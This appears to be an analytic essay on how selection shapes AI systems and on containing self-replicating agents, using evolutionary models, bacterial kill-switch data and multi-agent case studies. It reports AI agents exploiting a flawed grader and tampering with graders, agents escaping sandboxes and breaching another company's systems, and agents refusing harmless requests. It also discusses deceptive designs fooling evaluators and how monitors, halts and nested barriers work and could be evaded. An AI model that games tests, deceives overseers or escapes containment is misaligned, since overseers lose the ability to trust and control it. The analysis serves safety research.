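They also measured two isolated systems over 20 rounds. In one, the average harmfulness of responses to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The experiment had no matched system with outside correction, so it doesn't show that isolation caused the rise. If isolation is the cause, outside reviewers could help, though letting information in complicates containment.

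To test directly whether speed, novelty and safety conflict, researchers could run the same open-ended search many times, varying the rate of production, the reward for novelty and the amount of checking, and then use hidden tests to count the harmful artifacts. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a task that would suit this, in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. The strong claim would gain support if researchers tuned each method as well as they could and still found none that improved one of the three without worsening another. It would fail if better oversight kept improving all three.

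Ecoffet and colleagues also propose stopping a search partway through, copying it, and letting each copy continue with different random choices. Researchers could clear the system as safe before copying it, then record how long each copy stayed safe. This would measure how long a clearance remains valid, which is more useful for scheduling tests than knowing whether the conflict is strictly unavoidable.

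Slowing a system down may not help if its tests reward the wrong thing, because it would reach the same bad behaviour later. The delay would still be useful if people used it to find the fault in the tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) argues that the central challenge is keeping AI evolution directed at what people intend, rather than simply controlling its speed.

### What strict oversight could cost

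Open-ended search can make systems safer by finding attacks that human testers wouldn't think of, so that developers can fix the weaknesses before release. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit, but point out that the same search can produce new failures as the system moves beyond what anyone has tested. Developers also can't count the weaknesses the search missed, so if they find 50, they don't know whether there were 55 or 5,000.

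Groups of AI agents can't be relied on to regulate themselves, although some researchers expect them to develop cooperative habits and do so. Agents can coordinate, but they may coordinate on something harmful. Wang and colleagues found a thread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about destroying human civilisation. Later participants neither objected to the thread nor reported it, and some added details. Wang and colleagues selected their cases for being alarming, so we can't infer much from them about how often agents correct one another.

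The strongest objection to strict limits is that they would prevent valuable discoveries. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found a version of this problem. Giving agents examples of refusals made them safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. Sheth and colleagues reply that the limits should depend on the stakes, with more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. This is sensible where the stakes are clear beforehand, but it is harder to apply to scientific research, where the same line of work may lead to both the most valuable discovery and the most dangerous one.

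## What selection favours when people decide which AI systems are copied

People who test AI systems usually also decide which ones to keep running, sell or build on. These decisions are a form of selection, and over many rounds they can change the systems in ways nobody intended. Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of differences between parents and offspring.

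### Selection and transmission

When variants leave exact copies of themselves, selection can only raise the average score. Offspring that differ from their parents require a second term. Let $z$ be any trait, such as the number of kinds of task an agent can do. Type $n$ makes up a share $x_n$ of the population, has trait value $z_n$ and leaves $f_n$ offspring, whose average trait value is $z'_n$. If $\bar{f}$ is the average number of offspring, the average trait changes in one generation by

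$$\Delta\bar{z} = \text{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar{f}},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n \frac{f_n}{\bar{f}}\,(z'_n - z_n).$$

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the effect of transmission, which is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

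Suppose half of the agents can do 10 kinds of task and have three successors each, while the other half can do 6 and have one each. The average starts at 8. If successors matched their parents, three-quarters of the next generation would do 10 kinds of task and the average would be 9, so the selection term is +1. But suppose the better agents often make mistakes when designing their successors, which can do only 8 on average, while the weaker agents' successors can still do 6. The transmission term is then $\frac{3}{4} \times (-2) = -1.5$, and the average falls to 7.5 even though people favoured the better agents.

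How reliably each type is copied can also decide which one wins. If a type leaves two offspring but only 40% of them work, it multiplies by 0.8 per generation. A type that leaves one offspring, which works 95% of the time, multiplies by 0.95 and takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

### A tree of possible programs

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and reversible, but an AI system that designs its successor might change almost everything at once. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces the usual biological model with a tree of possible programs that never stops branching and never leads back to an earlier program. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that people don't control. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive,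 and this allocation is the program's fitness.

Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor. If every successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall towards zero, because people have no other program to choose.

When there are alternatives, a program's own fitness matters less in the long run than its ability to found a line of successful designers. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. Start with one copy of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of its lineage after $s$ rounds. The lineage exponent is

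$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

the factor by which the lineage multiplies per round, averaged over the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten rounds, A's lineage has a size of 3 and B's has a size of 512. Their exponents are 1 and 2. Judging programs only by their own performance would have favoured A. Weak descendants can also be a necessary step towards strong ones, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

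Harris proves that average fitness reaches its maximum under two further conditions. One is that the fitness of the programs that can arise has an upper limit, $f^*$. The other, called η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies like itself. Locked copies preserve past gains when a redesign goes wrong.

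If $f^* = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95 eventually appears, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per round. The comparison group is every program except locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. Programs in this group with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. The rest are unlocked and can have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that leave the group, so they multiply within it by at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The whole group therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per round, and the locked copies outgrow it. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

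It isn't enough for every program to have a 10% chance of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, because that successor may itself produce poor designs. This weaker condition guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of fitness won't fall below $\eta f^*$, which is 0.2 here.

η-locking with bounded fitness therefore guarantees improvement, but also a plateau. Locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population, and fitness levels off at its limit. If fitness has no limit, the guarantee fails. Harris gives an example in which average fitness grows without bound while programs with zero fitness keep making up almost 90% of the population, for $\eta = 0.1$. Even with a limit, a tiny share of bad programs may matter if one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

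### When a good impression earns copies

Selection favours whatever earns copies, which may not be what people want. Suppose evaluators score AI systems on how capable they seem. One design has 10 points of real capability and scores 10. Another has only 8 but gains 3 more by misleading the evaluators, so it scores 11. If people allocate copies in proportion to the scores, the second design multiplies 1.1 times as fast as the first. The table shows how the two designs' shares change from an equal start, assuming every copy is exact.

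| Rounds | Share of the deceptive design | Average score | Average real capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.50 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 72% | 10.72 | 8.56 |
| 50 | 99% | 10.99 | 8.02 |

Evaluators would see steady improvement while real capability declined. The Price equation gives the same result if $z$ is real capability, because the covariance of $z$ with fitness is negative. Average $z$ falls by 0.048 in the first round. The deceptive design can mislead evaluators without any intent to deceive. For example, it might write in a confident tone that they mistake for competence.

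Harris proves more generally that capability and deception both approach their highest reachable values if fitness is the sum of the two, they vary independently from one design to the next, and η-locking and bounded fitness hold. In the example, a design with 10 points of capability and 3 of deception would eventually appear and replace the other two, so the loss of capability would be temporary but the deception would remain.

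If evaluators catch the deceptive design with probability $q$ and give it no copies when they do, it receives $11(1 - q)$ copies on average. It loses its advantage once $q$ exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%, so modest vigilance would be enough here. However, selection would then favour any variant that was harder to catch.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. A system then couldn't gain copies by flattering or misleading people, because their opinions wouldn't affect the result. But the same arithmetic applies to any flaw in an automatic test. If exploiting a bug in the scoring program is worth 3 points, the design that exploits it also reaches 72% after ten rounds.

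*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Developers can repair known flaws in a test, but a system skilled at exploiting tests may also be good at hiding that it has done so. Some of the qualities people most want to select for, such as honesty in unfamiliar situations, have no objective test, so removing human judgement entirely would leave them unselected. A more promising arrangement might use automatic tests to allocate most copies and let people veto systems they consider unsafe, though the veto would bring back some reward for fooling people.

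Harris's model leaves out much that could change these results. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or change their designs in response to what people and other programs do. They also can't merge code from different lineages, although exchanging useful parts speeds up adaptation in bacteria and is routine in software. Most importantly, Harris assumes that people keep control of the computing power.

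### Breeders and ecosystems

A 2026 exchange in the journal *PNAS* was about how safe that assumption is. It grew out of a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued that AI development already meets the minimal conditions for natural selection because AI systems differ, some spread more than others, and later systems inherit features of earlier ones. Hendrycks expected this to produce selfish systems that seek power.

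Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that a process can meet these conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. AI developers borrow ideas from competing lineages, make large changes at once and choose with some foresight. A better comparison is domestication, in which breeders select animals for traits they want, including docility. The essential feature is control over reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated by that standard, since most roam unsupervised. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

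Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* but find it less reassuring. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, the digital world in which parasites evolved without anyone selecting them, is an ecosystem scenario inside a closed computer. Müller and colleagues warn that even very simple systems evolve cheating and manipulation under such conditions, so AI systems could be dangerous before they reach human-level intelligence.

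*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives one reason why a breeder scenario might turn into an ecosystem scenario. Breeding animals for richer milk or softer fur doesn't help them escape, but selecting AI systems for intelligence may also make them better at deceiving people and evading control.

The second reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose overseers delete 99% of unauthorised copies in each round but only 90% of the copies of an evasive variant. The variant's copies are then ten times as likely to survive each round. If the variant starts as one copy in a thousand, it makes up about half of the survivors after three rounds. Deleting more of the ordinary copies would increase the variant's advantage.

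Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over reproduction must be absolute and complete. The example doesn't quite support that, because a lineage can have an advantage over another and still die out. If each surviving copy makes five more, the ordinary lineage shrinks to 5% of its size each round and the evasive one to 50%, so both die out. The evasive lineage can grow only if each survivor makes more than ten copies, or if a still more evasive variant appears before the lineage dies out. Imperfect control can therefore work if it is strong enough from the start, but it leaves little room for error.

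### Is today's AI domesticated?

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that nothing in current AI development resembles an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards one, but people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues also argued that no one controls the copying of openly released models, which hobbyists, companies and criminals all modify for their own purposes. Boudry compares this to the history of crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without a central plan. A criminal who selects models for their ability to attack computers is also a breeder, and the resulting harm comes from the criminal's bad intentions.

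That distinction about causes is fair but only slightly reassuring. A model bred to evade filters and spread would be well equipped to keep spreading after people stopped choosing which models to copy. Knowing whether people make those choices today is therefore not enough to settle the dispute.

Boudry also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and are no harder to control. The example shows that capability in one domain can grow enormously without producing a drive for power. But chess programs are a weak comparison for agents that can write code and use the internet, because no chess move gives a program access to anything outside the game.

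In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) describe a problem that arises even when breeders are fully in charge. People can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing. A billion uses would then produce about 10,000 failures. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But a dog that bites without warning can hurt only a few people before its owner notices, while a company can run millions of copies of a flawed model at once.

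Boudry and Harris also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a language model merely imitates the deceptive people in its training text. A moth's deceptive markings help spread its genes, whereas a deployed model gains nothing by fooling a user. On Boudry's account, Darwinian deception would have to be heritable and help its bearers reproduce over many generations. Harris's model shows how this could happen without any AI system going feral, because deceptive designs could mislead the evaluators who decide which designs to copy. Boudry anticipates this objection and argues that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception reduces the models' fitness, but this is true only of deception the companies notice.

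Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. The experiments make Boudry's confidence harder to justify because they show that one necessary ability exists. But they don't establish that uncontrolled evolution is imminent, because a single successful copy is still far from a population that keeps reproducing, passes on its differences and survives attempts to remove it.

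Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that human control of reproduction is decisive, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry also expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and then to face a long arms race with defenders, much as computer viruses have. The two sides disagree mainly about how near the loss of control is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that evolution deserves more attention in debates about AI risk, but puts the danger further off than Müller and colleagues do.

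They also differ on how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues want regulation based on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too, and cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. His objection is strongest against measures that would give up large benefits. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because hardly any useful application depends on them.

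### Measuring how close a system is to evolving

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they have a way to tell which one they are looking at. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the agent and its surrounding software, and checks for five properties:

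- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later instances.
- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging its components.
- Rewards, benchmarks, market success or survival favour some variants over others.
- It has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which trace each version's prompts, memories, tools and model components. They would make release depend on conditions such as signed agents that developers can revoke, independent logs of risky actions, and a ban on agents acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves.

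The five properties are a useful checklist, but they aren't yet the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh call for. Many ordinary commercial agents already have memories, face competition and use the internet, so the first property largely determines which agents the checklist singles out. A yes-or-no answer also hides large differences between agents. An auditor could instead estimate how many further copies each unauthorised copy would make, on average, before someone removed it. A lineage will die out if that average is below one and can grow if it is above one. The auditor would need to update the estimate regularly, since both the agents and the defences change.

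Lineage records would be valuable even if no system ever escaped. If researchers knew which variants people copied and why, they could calculate the terms of the Price equation and see whether a trait such as evasiveness was spreading because evaluators favoured it or because it kept appearing in new designs. Evaluators would need a better test if they were favouring the trait, but if it kept reappearing, the way the systems produce their successors would need to change.

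### Penalties and what follows them

Lo and Zhao's model, completed in November 2026, covers AI systems under human control and after that control ends. An AI instance can spend a share $c$ of its resources on a service to people, defined as aligned behaviour, or use all its resources to replicate. While people control copying, they penalise instances that they judge to be self-directed. If they judged perfectly, selection would favour aligned instances whenever the penalty was larger than $c$.

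When people judge imperfectly, instances can also put on a display of alignment or escape to places where the penalty doesn't apply. The table shows each type's growth relative to an instance that uses no resources on alignment, display or escape and faces no penalty. It assumes that alignment takes up 10% of an instance's resources, display 15% and escape 20%, and that people misjudge one instance in ten.

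| Penalty for instances judged self-directed | Self-directed | Aligned | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Selection favours alignment only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties also fall on aligned instances that people misjudge, which makes a reliable display a net advantage. Better judgement works better than a carefully chosen penalty. If people misjudged only one instance in twenty, even the maximum penalty would favour alignment. However, no penalty would favour alignment if display put instances at less of a disadvantage than alignment does.

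Once people stop controlling copying, alignment lasts only if something else rewards it. In the model, a shared failure occasionally hits every instance of a lineage, and people help instances recover. If they help only the aligned ones, alignment works like insurance, costing a little in normal times but saving part of the lineage in a disaster. Let $p$ be the chance of a failure in each AI generation and $h$ the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can restore. With perfect recognition of aligned instances and no other rewards, selection favours aligned behaviour in a share

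$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,h$$

of cases, or zero if this is negative. With $p = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$, the share is 50% for a lineage that can't restore itself. It falls to 31% when $h$ is 0.2, and reaches zero when $h$ is about 0.53. Recognition matters as much as dependence. Even if the lineage can't restore itself, people must identify aligned and self-directed instances correctly more than about 74% of the time for selection to favour any alignment at all.

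The partial shares depend on instances of a lineage acting independently. If they all act alike, selection favours either complete alignment or none. Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents showed that copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so real lineages may lie between independent and identical behaviour.

People may also stop providing the insurance. Telling aligned instances from self-directed ones takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so individuals gain by leaving the work to others. Growth in the number of AI instances can have a similar effect by leaving too little human help for each one. Lo and Zhao show that if people help indiscriminately and alignment takes 5% of resources, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation.

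Where some incentive remains, the decline can be slow enough to miss. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more through the first human generation after control ended, but then fell towards 48%, 38% and 20%, getting close to those values after 12 to 45 human generations. The final share of 20% is below the one-third that the model requires for the human population to survive.

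These figures are illustrative, because Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects human population growth and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. But the order of events matters under a wide range of values. Aligned systems keep their lead if people can reliably recognise and reward them before giving up control of copying. If people learn to do so only afterwards, aligned systems have to recover from whatever share they have left.

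## Containment when there are many agents and an open boundary

People can decide which systems to copy only as long as no copies escape. Biologists face the same problem with engineered bacteria, which may be useful in a factory or a patient's gut but should die if they leave it. They have measured how often their safeguards fail, and the same arithmetic applies to any large population.

### Bacteria that should die outside

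One safeguard is a kill switch, a group of added genes that poisons the cell when conditions change. It might respond to cold, for example, killing bacteria soon after they leave a patient's warm gut. Biologists can also make bacteria depend on a synthetic nutrient by redesigning several essential proteins to work only if they contain an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. The laboratory supplies this amino acid, and a cell that leaves can't get it elsewhere.

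The escape rate is the share of cells that survive where the safeguard should have killed them. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a rate below one in 100 million. In 2017 Finn Stirling and co-workers reported that fewer than one in 100,000 bacteria had escaped a cold-activated kill switch after ten days in the guts of mice, which isn't enough to show that the switch met the guideline. Making bacteria depend on synthetic nutrients has worked much better. In 2015 Daniel Mandell and co-workers found no escapees from their best strains, in tests that could have detected a rate of about two in a trillion. That year, Alexis Rovner and co-workers also found none among about 100 billion cells of similar bacteria.

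Kill switches are hard to maintain because they slow growth. A little of the poison tends to leak out even in safe conditions, so a cell with a broken switch outgrows its neighbours. Suppose such a cell leaves 5% more descendants per generation. If one cell in 100 million starts with a broken switch, its descendants will make up half the population after about 380 generations, or eight weeks at the pace of Lenski's flasks. A low escape rate on the first day is therefore a poor predictor of the rate two months later.

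Needing a nutrient that is always present burdens a cell much less, so a mutant that can live without the nutrient has little advantage until it leaves the place where the nutrient is supplied. A cell would also need several mutations to live without the nutrient, because several of its proteins depend on it.

### A small chance, many times over

Let $p$ be the chance that any one cell escapes. The chance that it doesn't is $1 - p$, and if the $N$ cells in a population are independent, the chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

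$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. At the guideline's limit, $p = 10^{-8}$, a million cells have a 1% chance of producing an escapee. With 100 million cells the chance is 63%, and with a billion it is 99.995%.

A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion cells, so at that limit we should expect 10,000 escapees. Even if the true rate for Mandell's strains were as low as two in a trillion, a litre would have an 86% chance of containing at least one. Finding no escapees in a laboratory test therefore can't guarantee containment in a factory. Escapees still have to feed themselves and compete with wild bacteria, so most would probably die out.

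Adding a second safeguard can greatly improve containment. If each safeguard fails in one cell in a million, and the failures need separate mutations, both fail in only one cell in a trillion. But if a single mutation can disable both, the second adds almost no protection.

### Agents that share weights and messages

The formula assumes that each individual fails independently of the rest. Copies of an AI model share weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so a situation that leads one copy to break a rule will often lead others to do the same. Agents can also tell one another what they have found. These two kinds of dependence have different effects. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way out.

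| How the agents depend on one another | Chance that at least one finds a way out | Average number that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 63% | 1 |
| Identical behaviour, no messages | 1% | 1 |
| Independent searches, with every discovery shared | 63% | 63 |

If all 100 agents behave identically, an escape is less likely, but if one happens, they all escape together. If the agents instead share their discoveries, the chance of a first discovery stays the same, but every agent can then use it.

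Sharing can also let agents complete an escape that none would manage alone. Suppose an escape takes two steps, and each agent has a separate 1% chance of discovering each step. If 100 agents work alone, the chance that any of them finds both is about 1%. If they share what they learn, the group only needs someone to find each step, and the chance rises to 40%. Gene exchange sped up adaptation in Cooper's bacteria in the same way, by combining beneficial mutations.

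Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), argues that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless individually and gave them to separate Claude agents, so monitoring each agent separately failed to catch the campaign. Anderson also points to shared environments, such as a company's code repository, where something that leads one agent astray could affect every agent that reads it, even if no agent sends a message.

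*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that pressure to conform could lock a whole network of agents into a position that none of them held at first. It also warns that agents could attack the infrastructure people use to verify them. These concerns remain mostly theoretical for large networks, and Anderson cites one 2026 study that found the spread of bad behaviour between agents easy to prevent for now.

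Anderson advises making the monitor a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family, so that they are less likely to share a blind spot.

### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 recorded how quickly a shortcut can spread. Clark describes the set-up in *Import AI 472*. One hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some unsolved. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof the grading program accepted.

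The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the grader. The others learned of it through the library and later through messages, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to get credit for the remaining 34 problems. Anyone watching only the score would have thought the agents were solving problems nearly twice as fast, when they had stopped solving them.

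Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine did so without much hesitation, and five refused at first but gave in. Another 24 refused and objected, while 62 never noticed what was happening and kept working on proofs until no problems were left.

The rules favoured agents that cheated. The first accepted proof closed a problem for everyone else, so an honest agent could lose it to a cheating rival that had done far less work. Some of the agents that gave in had also seen others go unpunished and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The instruction not to cheat was not enforced, and the grader was a poor proxy for real mathematics because passing it no longer meant that a proof was sound.

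The objectors sent warnings, posted in public, announced a boycott and filed bug reports. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, these complaints went to a channel that the researchers read only after the run. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, so it made no difference that objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14.

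All the agents ran on the same model but behaved quite differently, apparently because each had its own mathematical persona and saw different events. Shared weights therefore don't make failures perfectly correlated. In this case the shared library contributed more to the failures than the shared weights did, because agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there and copied the method.

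The DeepMind researchers disagree with removing the library. The objectors discovered the fraud because the proofs were visible, and according to The Next Web, the researchers think cutting communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. They prefer open channels that people can inspect, with penalties that increase for repeated offences. They seem right about the first cheat, which didn't depend on the library. But the library clearly helped the later ones, and the researchers did not report a version without it, so nobody knows how much more slowly the cheating would have spread. Holding each proof back until a second checker had approved it might have kept the benefit of sharing, though with some delay.

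The same behaviour appeared in several independent runs, so it was not an accident of one run. The exact proportions are less informative because they come from one model and one set of rules.

### OpenAI's pauses and what followed

A stronger boundary can limit how far the effects of agents' cheating travel, though it would not stop them from cheating inside it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls and pausing some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, with the company's largest planned run still on hold.

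On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made to the controls after July had proved insufficient.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's later account, reports that monitoring software detected the September escape within 15 minutes and a person started checking 3 minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours, whereas DeepMind's agents had needed only 27 minutes to use up every remaining problem.

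OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now handles its most advanced models. OpenAI says that alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, can't yet be relied on to prevent harm by itself. During research, the company therefore depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

The biggest change is that OpenAI's frontier training no longer has live internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the decision in October. OpenAI uses three nested barriers. A sandbox limits what each program may do, a virtual machine separates the program from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers.

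As with bacteria, three barriers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million when the failures are independent, but it could be close to 1% if one flaw opens all three. Testing the barriers with models similar to the contained one is useful because they are likely to find the same holes. Such testing protects less against a more capable successor, which may find holes that none of the testers could.

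OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to computers storing the permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

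If the central system goes down, the models' output also stops. A model in training therefore needs continuous permission to produce output, much as Mandell's bacteria needed their amino acid. The halt also has an advantage over a bacterial kill switch because it is outside the model. Training adjusts the model's weights and can't directly alter the halt, although a capable agent might attack it. Selection can still favour behaviour that doesn't trigger the halt, just as it favours copies that evade deletion.

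The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. That hour would have been too slow for the DeepMind run. By November, the system automatically stopped a job if it detected that a model had reached the internet. This removes the wait for that kind of failure, but cheating inside the boundary would not trigger the automatic stop.

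In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. It also reported that rebuilding its systems was very expensive and delayed research, but gave no figures for either.

### The evidence needed before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make for AI because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

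OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question in mathematics about the flow of fluids. By the escape formula, each agent's chance of escape would have to be below about one in a million for a group of that size to have less than a 1% chance of even one escape. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without an escape, even on the generous assumption that the agents are independent. Testers are unlikely to reach that confidence through trials alone, so a convincing safety case would have to explain why the barriers hold.

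The ban on live internet access also stops applying before public release, once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring from then on. A review at each stage makes sense if most of the learning happens before release. It would give less protection for an agent that keeps learning while people use it, because its training would continue with the boundary open.

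### One place to reproduce

A boundary is easier to defend if nothing can multiply outside it. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for physical robots that evolve. A central facility would mix or mutate the designs of successful parents, then print and assemble the new robots, so no robot would build its own offspring. The operators could count every robot, limit how many they make each day, test each one before release and stop evolution altogether by shutting the facility down.

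Eiben and colleagues worry about how many robots there are as well as how capable each one is. A robot as intelligent as an animal might do little harm alone, but a large group could exhaust local resources or cooperate on tasks that no single robot could manage. Central reproduction directly limits both the size of the group and how fast it grows.

They also consider how evolving robots might bypass the facility. They think robots are very unlikely to reproduce elsewhere, and operators could guard against this by controlling the supply of an ingredient every robot needs. They consider it more realistic that robots would stop reporting their activities, and suggest a compulsory data recorder like those in aircraft. Giving robots safe goals would not be enough because evolution could change those goals, so operators would have to check them again in each new robot. People might also grow fond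 of robots with big eyes or pleasant sounds and hesitate to use the kill switch.

The proposal only partly carries over to AI systems. Building another robot takes motors, batteries and a factory, while running another copy of a model takes a file and enough computing power. A company that keeps its weights secret and runs its models on its own chips has something like a reproduction centre, so its situation is close to the breeder scenario. Once the weights are public, or an agent can rent computers for itself, there is no single site that can be shut down to stop the copying.

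### What each limit would cost

Each way of tightening containment removes something that can help a system grow, but the growth lost and the safety gained vary widely. Reducing the number of agents gains a lot of safety for little lost growth when the speed of adaptation rises only with the logarithm of population size. In Desai and Fisher's example, a population of a billion adapts only 2.2 times as fast as one of a million. If each individual has a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping per generation, the larger population has a 63% chance of an escape in each generation and the smaller one 0.1%. The smaller population needs more generations to get equally far, but it is still far safer over that whole period. The tradeoff is worse when a job splits easily into separate parts, which is where Anthropic finds simple groups of agents most useful today.

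Developers can cut off agents' outside access and still give them outside information. The self-play systems that benefited from documents used stored collections, which developers can bring in while letting nothing out. Over a live connection, even agents that are only supposed to read send something out with every page request. Stored material will presumably stop yielding new problems at some point, but the experiments were too short to show when.

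Experiments on gene exchange and on partly separated groups suggest that less sharing has mixed effects on growth. Keeping training tasks and scoring fixed makes versions easier to compare but gives a learner more time to find flaws in a test.

In the table, "measured" means an experiment compared similar systems with and without the limit, or at different levels of it. Most of those systems were far simpler than a frontier training run.

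| Limit | Likely cost in growth | Basis for the cost | Hazard reduced | Basis for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents | Slower growth, usually by much less than the cut in numbers; more for work that splits into parts | Measured in yeast, inferred for AI | A first escape | Inferred from the escape formula |
| Less sharing | Fewer combined discoveries, though some separation preserves variety | Measured in bacteria and groups of people, inferred for AI | A cheat or a way out spreading between agents | Inferred; DeepMind reported no run without sharing |
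| No outside access | An earlier stall as new problems run out | Measured for stored documents, inferred for live internet | Harm to outside systems | Inferred |
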